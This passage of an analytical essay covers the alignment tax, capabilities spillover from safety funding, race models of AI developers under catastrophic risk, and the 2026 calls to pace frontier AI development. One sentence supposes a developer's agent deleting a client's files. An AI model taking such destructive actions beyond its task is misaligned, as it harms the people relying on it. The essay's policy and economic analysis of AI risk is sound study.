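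With only 26 models, the correlations are also imprecise. The 95 percent interval for Discrim-Eval runs from roughly −6 to 64 percent, and it is probably too narrow because it treats the models as independent when several come from the same families. Newer models could behave differently. Ren and colleagues left out research on transparency and hidden backdoors because those fields had no well-established benchmarks. Their conclusion that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for research goes further than this evidence supports, since a theory can be right even if a benchmark based on it is poor.

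They advise researchers to put less effort into problems that larger models will probably solve anyway. That is sensible when the benchmark measures the problem well, but a rising score on one safety test doesn't mean that overall risk is falling. The increase in ability that improved TruthfulQA scores also gave models more knowledge useful for weapons.

Ren and colleagues think researchers may present capabilities work as safety work to attract grants, and companies may do so for public relations. They criticise Google DeepMind for using one version of a bias test as a safety measure, although scores on it had a 76.8 percent correlation with capabilities.

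### Safety work that pays for itself

Some alignment researchers see spillover as an advantage. *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), from the technology company AE Studio, argues that researchers should look for methods that make AI both safer and more capable, because companies would adopt them out of self-interest. Its ideal is a method that removes the risk of extinction and improves performance so much that companies would have to use it to compete. The essay's main example is RLHF, which Bai and colleagues found improved the performance of large models. The leading companies all adopted it, probably more for commercial reasons than out of concern about catastrophe.

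AE Studio also surveyed more than 100 grant-funded alignment researchers. About 70 percent disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work that might also advance capabilities. Respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to such work than they turned out to be. The survey shows that this view is common among alignment researchers, but it does not show that the spillover is harmless.

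The argument about adoption is strong, since a safety method does nothing if developers refuse to use it. The evidence for a negative tax is weaker. The essay compares GPT-4 with its pretrained version, the kind of baseline that made InstructGPT's tax look strongly negative. A commenter argued that the model would have been at least as capable if OpenAI had told its raters to reward only helpful answers and ignore harmlessness. If so, training the model to be harmless may still have made it less capable than training it only to be helpful.

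A method that improves performance can still have a high opportunity cost. Suppose a company has $10 million to spend on either an alignment method that would add $12 million to its product's value or ordinary engineering that would add $15 million. The alignment method more than pays for itself, but choosing it means giving up the extra $3 million from engineering. Another commenter noted that alignment work could improve AI on average even if a safe superintelligence remained harder to build than a dangerous one.

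Companies have a reason to fund profitable methods themselves. A philanthropist who funds one may only make it and its capabilities spillover arrive sooner, with money that could have supported research no company would fund. Ren and colleagues similarly advise focusing on problems that scaling won't solve.

Companies may not recognise that a method is profitable until someone demonstrates it. A grant for that first demonstration could do a lot of good, but the case for further grants is much weaker once companies start to invest. If the research remains unprofitable, companies need a different incentive to fund it. Nielsen (2024) describes the alignment problem partly as getting markets and other institutions to favour technologies that reduce danger, which could mean making developers pay for the risks they create.

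### When leakage reverses the benefit of funding

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026, unreviewed preprint) shows how spillover could make extra safety funding useless or harmful. In the model, an organisation arranges cooperation between AI companies, charges them a fee and spends the money on alignment research. A share of that money, ρ, ends up advancing capabilities. The plan works if safety research reaches a required level before the leading company is ready to launch.

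In simplified notation, more funding can make the plan work only if ρ is below

A / (A + B)

A measures how much a dollar helps if all of it goes to safety, and B measures how much it hurts if all of it leaks. If A and B are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If B is four times A, it is 20 percent. Above the threshold, no amount of funding is enough. Below it, leakage still increases the funding the plan needs. When A and B are equal, 25 percent leakage doubles that funding, and 40 percent multiplies it by five.

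This version assumes that faster safety research takes full effect immediately. In a stricter version, safety knowledge accumulates over time. Once funding is very large, quadrupling it halves the time that safety research needs but cuts the time until launch to about a quarter. With any leakage, a large enough budget therefore makes the launch come before safety research is finished, even if a moderate budget might have let the research finish in time.

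That result depends on capabilities continuing to speed up in proportion to the leaked money, with no diminishing returns. Leakage from today's safety budgets would also be small. If a quarter of the $1.85 billion that philanthropists expect to give in 2026 leaked, that would be less than $500 million, or about 0.2 percent of corporate AI investment in 2024. To speed up AI noticeably, that money would have to be far more productive than ordinary investment, as critics of RLHF believe the money spent on it was.

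Kapelko proposes funding only projects whose leakage is below a limit, using Ren and colleagues' correlation to measure leakage. But that correlation measures how closely benchmark scores follow ability across existing models, not what share of a grant will advance capabilities. A project could try to improve scores on a benchmark that has no correlation with ability and still discover a training method that every developer uses to build more capable models.

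## How competition changes what developers will pay for safety

A company that pays for safety bears the whole alignment tax, but most of the people it protects are outside the company. Suppose monitoring costs a developer $200 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. The expected saving to society is $1 billion a year. If the developer has only $5 billion to lose, its own expected saving is $50 million a year, so it has no financial reason to pay for monitoring. To break even, it would have to bear $20 billion of the damage, or a fifth of the total.

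A company earns less if safety work weakens or delays its product, even without rivals, but competition adds to this alignment tax because the company can also lose its customers. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike worries about even a 10 percent tax because companies whose software relies on a language model can easily switch to another supplier. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and attracted more users, though Leike warns that the products also differed in other ways.

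### How much safety teams give up to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

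Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. When e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The other important number is μ, and the larger it is, the less a team gains by dropping precautions. When μ is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable rival by dropping them.

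Suppose the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to this position, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

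s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When μ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the probability of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent.

The two teams gain nothing as a group by giving up safety. Each wins half the time whether both choose complete safety or both choose a safety level of 0.5, but complete safety would give each an expected payoff of 0.5 instead of 0.25. However, if one team chose complete safety, the other could do better by choosing slightly less, so neither can rely on the other to stay completely safe.

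The table uses the paper's formulas to show how the probability of disaster depends on what the teams know.

| μ | Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
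| 4 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 4% | 27% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk or leaves it at zero. More teams usually raise the risk, except when μ is large and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is 1. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the second team can overtake it by choosing just under 0.2, and would prefer that nearly 20 percent chance of success to letting a hated rival win. If the leader chooses 0.3, the second team would have to abandon safety completely to overtake, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader therefore settles on 0.3. With enmity at 0.5, the same lead would allow a safety level of 0.6. Because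 a smaller lead allows less safety, knowing a rival's progress is most dangerous when the race is close.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. Their percentages are only illustrative because nobody can measure μ or e. Their model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *ai arms race* objects that AI systems need some safety to work at all in the real world. That would keep teams from skipping safety entirely, but they could still choose less of it than society would want.

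### When the size of the disaster stops mattering

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks when firms would launch a risky AI. In his model, two firms compete for a prize worth V. The firm that launches first pays an entry cost I. If the launch is safe, which has probability π, the other firm gets a share S of the prize and the leader keeps the rest. If the launch goes wrong, each firm loses D. Their expected payoffs are

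leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a disaster is the same in both, so it drops out when a firm compares leading with following. A firm prefers to lead once V is above

V_P = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

For the launch to be worth its risk to the leader, V must be above a different threshold:

V_S = [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

Suppose the entry cost is 1, the follower's share is 0.1, the chance of a safe launch is 0.9 and the loss is 100. Then V_P is 1/0.72, or about 1.4, and V_S is 11/0.81, or about 13.6. Tan calls the range between V_P and V_S the "suicide region". If the prize is worth 5, which is within this range, the leader expects to lose 6.95 and the follower 9.55. Each firm would therefore rather lead than follow, although both would be better off if neither launched.

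Someone who counted both firms' losses would launch only if the prize were worth more than 23.3. Counting the losses of people outside the two firms would raise that threshold further. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, V_S would rise to about 125, but the firms would still race for a prize worth 1.4. A larger loss therefore widens the gap between the two thresholds without discouraging either firm from racing. Kapelko gives the correct condition for a gap to exist, which here is a loss above 1.25. Tan's own version wrongly includes the value of the prize.

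The result depends on the assumption that if one firm holds back, its rival will launch with the same chance of disaster. Waiting then saves the entry cost but doesn't reduce the danger. If the rival would also wait, a firm should compare launching with neither firm launching, and the relevant threshold is 13.6. Tan discusses a 2025 RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that mutual restraint can be stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. He replies that they modelled the choice before a race begins, while he models a race already under way. They disagree about how rivals would behave, which can't be determined from Tan's algebra.

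Tan also assumes that safety improves with research time, but he calculates his thresholds for a single moment and doesn't work out how long firms would wait. In his formula, the chance of a safe launch after τ years is 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is the rate of safety progress. If λ is 0.5, it takes 4.6 years to reach a 90 percent chance and another 1.4 years to reach 95 percent. A firm with no rival might willingly wait the extra 1.4 years. Tan's model explains why a firm in a race may not, but it can't be used to calculate how much the race would shorten the wait.

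A firm that thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to race. If the winner takes the whole prize, the threshold for racing becomes

[I − D(π_self − π_rival)] / π_self

With the same entry cost and loss, a firm that rates its own launch as 90 percent safe and its rival's as 89 percent safe has a threshold of zero. It would be willing to launch even for a worthless prize, because it thinks it is preventing a more dangerous launch. Two rivals can each believe their own launch is the safer one. The worse they think a disaster would be, the more reason this belief gives them to race.

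Tan proposes changing the payoffs by sharing the prize or making the leader liable. In the example, if the follower received about 48 percent of the prize, the threshold for racing would rise to 23.3, the same as the threshold for both firms together. Companies could arrange this through a windfall clause, a promise to share very large profits from AI.

If the winner took everything, the liability would have to be twice the shared loss, or 200. Tan accepts that no company or government could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks liability would work best for disasters that people survive. His formula charges a firm only when a launch goes wrong, but under his proposal a firm would lose its deposit whenever it launched without an independent safety certificate. A certain loss of 20 deters as much as a 10 percent chance of losing 200, so the deposit could be a tenth as large, though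 for a threat to everyone alive that would still be far more than any company owns.

### Customers, courts and a comfortable lead

Neither model includes customers who pay for reliability. A developer whose agent deletes a client's files will probably lose the client, so it has a commercial reason to prevent such faults. Customers have much less reason to pay extra to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people, and they can't easily tell which developer has reduced that risk.

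Courts can make a developer pay for some of the harm it causes to outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI regulations. Amodei also wants regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone isn't enough. In the opening example, a court could order the developer to pay for the whole $100 billion disaster, but the developer could lose only $5 billion.

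Investors may not punish caution as much as the models suggest. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day Amodei announced a delay in training. This one-day rise is weak evidence, because the company had been public for less than two weeks and other news could have contributed.

A large lead also gives a developer more time for safety work. If reliable monitoring showed that a firm's rival was still far from being able to launch, Tan expects the firm would wait until launching was worth the risk. But if monitoring showed that the leader was about to finish, the rival might rush out an unsafe system first. He therefore wants prize-sharing to accompany any monitoring.

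### The argument for staying at the frontier

Amodei argues that a safety-minded developer can change what its rivals do. In his second essay, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt Anthropic's safety methods and copy its practices to compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few recruits have told them, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

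In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this would mean that safety helps a company compete instead of holding it back. The evidence is mostly Amodei's own account, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. Recruits can also only reward practices they can see, so a company might adopt visible ones while cutting others.

Amodei accepts that the strategy involves a tension, because a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that its safety standards are still far too low to justify this. He adds that a company can also influence others from second place, which Amodei concedes in a footnote.

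The rule for spillover from safety research gives a rough test of the strategy. If each month of preparation lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points, and a company's presence brings the launch forward by three months, its influence must lower the probability by at least 0.9 points to offset the lost preparation. The speed-up is smaller if other companies would have hired the same people and raised the same money. Nobody has good estimates of the speed-up or of how much the company's influence lowers the risk.

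Tan sees a trap in believing that one's own company is safer, and cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples. Amodei says that the Race to the Top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is close to the reasoning Tan describes. A company could reject that reasoning about its American competitors and still accept it about China.

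### Appeals for a joint slowdown in 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more dangerous. Anthropic had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor reported that under the new version it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model is in much the same position, because it can be only as careful as its lead allows.

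More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, later signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* by AI Futures Project. The group uses "pacing" to mean influencing when developers build AI above a given level of capability. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes the safety researcher Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car and pacing to not fitting it with a rocket engine.

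The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, lists the main objections to the letter, including that it was naive about China and that the companies could, in theory, stop the work themselves. In the race models, every company might prefer a slower race and still lose by slowing down alone, which answers the second objection. That doesn't excuse the companies from taking steps that require little sacrifice, or from trying to reach an agreement.

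Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) proposed three steps: giving outside evaluators employee-level access, coordinating the pace of AI among democratic countries, and then seeking global coordination. He wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Now he thought that one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Admitting evaluators shrinks a company's lead far less than slowing down would, and the evaluators could also let rivals check that everyone was keeping to an agreement.

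Agreements between competitors are harder to arrange. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. He wanted companies to set voluntary standards while governments worked on laws. He also wanted restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, so that the United States could slow down without losing its lead.

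Altman agreed that pacing was needed and promised that OpenAI would accept similar evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, from the same magazine, reports that Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The replies fit the models well. Both rivals supported the general aim and OpenAI matched the least demanding step, but neither promised to give up a competitive advantage.

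The two governments with the most influence were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. The White House later agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and it backed embedded evaluators in a voluntary accord with American companies, but neither measure requires anyone to slow down.

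Tan predicts that a limited disaster won't slow the race unless it changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose. The months after the Hugging Face break-in partly test this prediction. Amodei named the incident as one of his two main reasons for wanting a slower pace, and both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work. These responses count against a simple reading of Tan's model, although the incident also threatened the companies' reputations and made regulation more likely. The effect was also limited. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that both companies kept releasing frontier models after September, and that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November.

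Anthropic then went further than its February policy required. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed pretraining as a precaution, not in response to a security incident. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay that long would use up about half of a three-month lead. The real loss could be smaller, since Anthropic had just released new AI systems and could keep working on other things. Still, neither model would lead us to expect even this much restraint in a close race.

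Rivals did not obviously slow down in response. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google had probably planned those releases long in advance, and it may be doing safety work that outsiders can't see. But a company that delays alone has to expect competitors to keep launching products.

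Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model to help improve future ones, except in safety research. Amodei wants a law that would make all developers wait 60 to 90 days. He called the 14-day period experimental, so it may be shorter partly because Anthropic is cautious about an untested rule. We would also expect this difference from the race models, since a company can accept a longer wait if its rivals have to wait too.

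Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that six METR researchers have had employee-like access to Anthropic's new models since mid-October. The article also suggests a law may have a better chance once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, though Trump could veto it. Some critics want to go further than Anthropic's CEO, Amodei. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, criticizes Amodei from the other side, arguing that established companies would write the rules and shut out newcomers, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the regulators.

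A waiting period for every American developer would reduce the pressure they put on each other, but it wouldn't apply to Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the wait delayed each new generation by a full 90 days and Chinese developers didn't slow down, the lead would be gone after two to four generations. The loss should be smaller in practice, because American developers could keep improving their systems during the wait with older models and human researchers. Export controls might also slow Chinese developers, and they would have less to copy while American models were unreleased.
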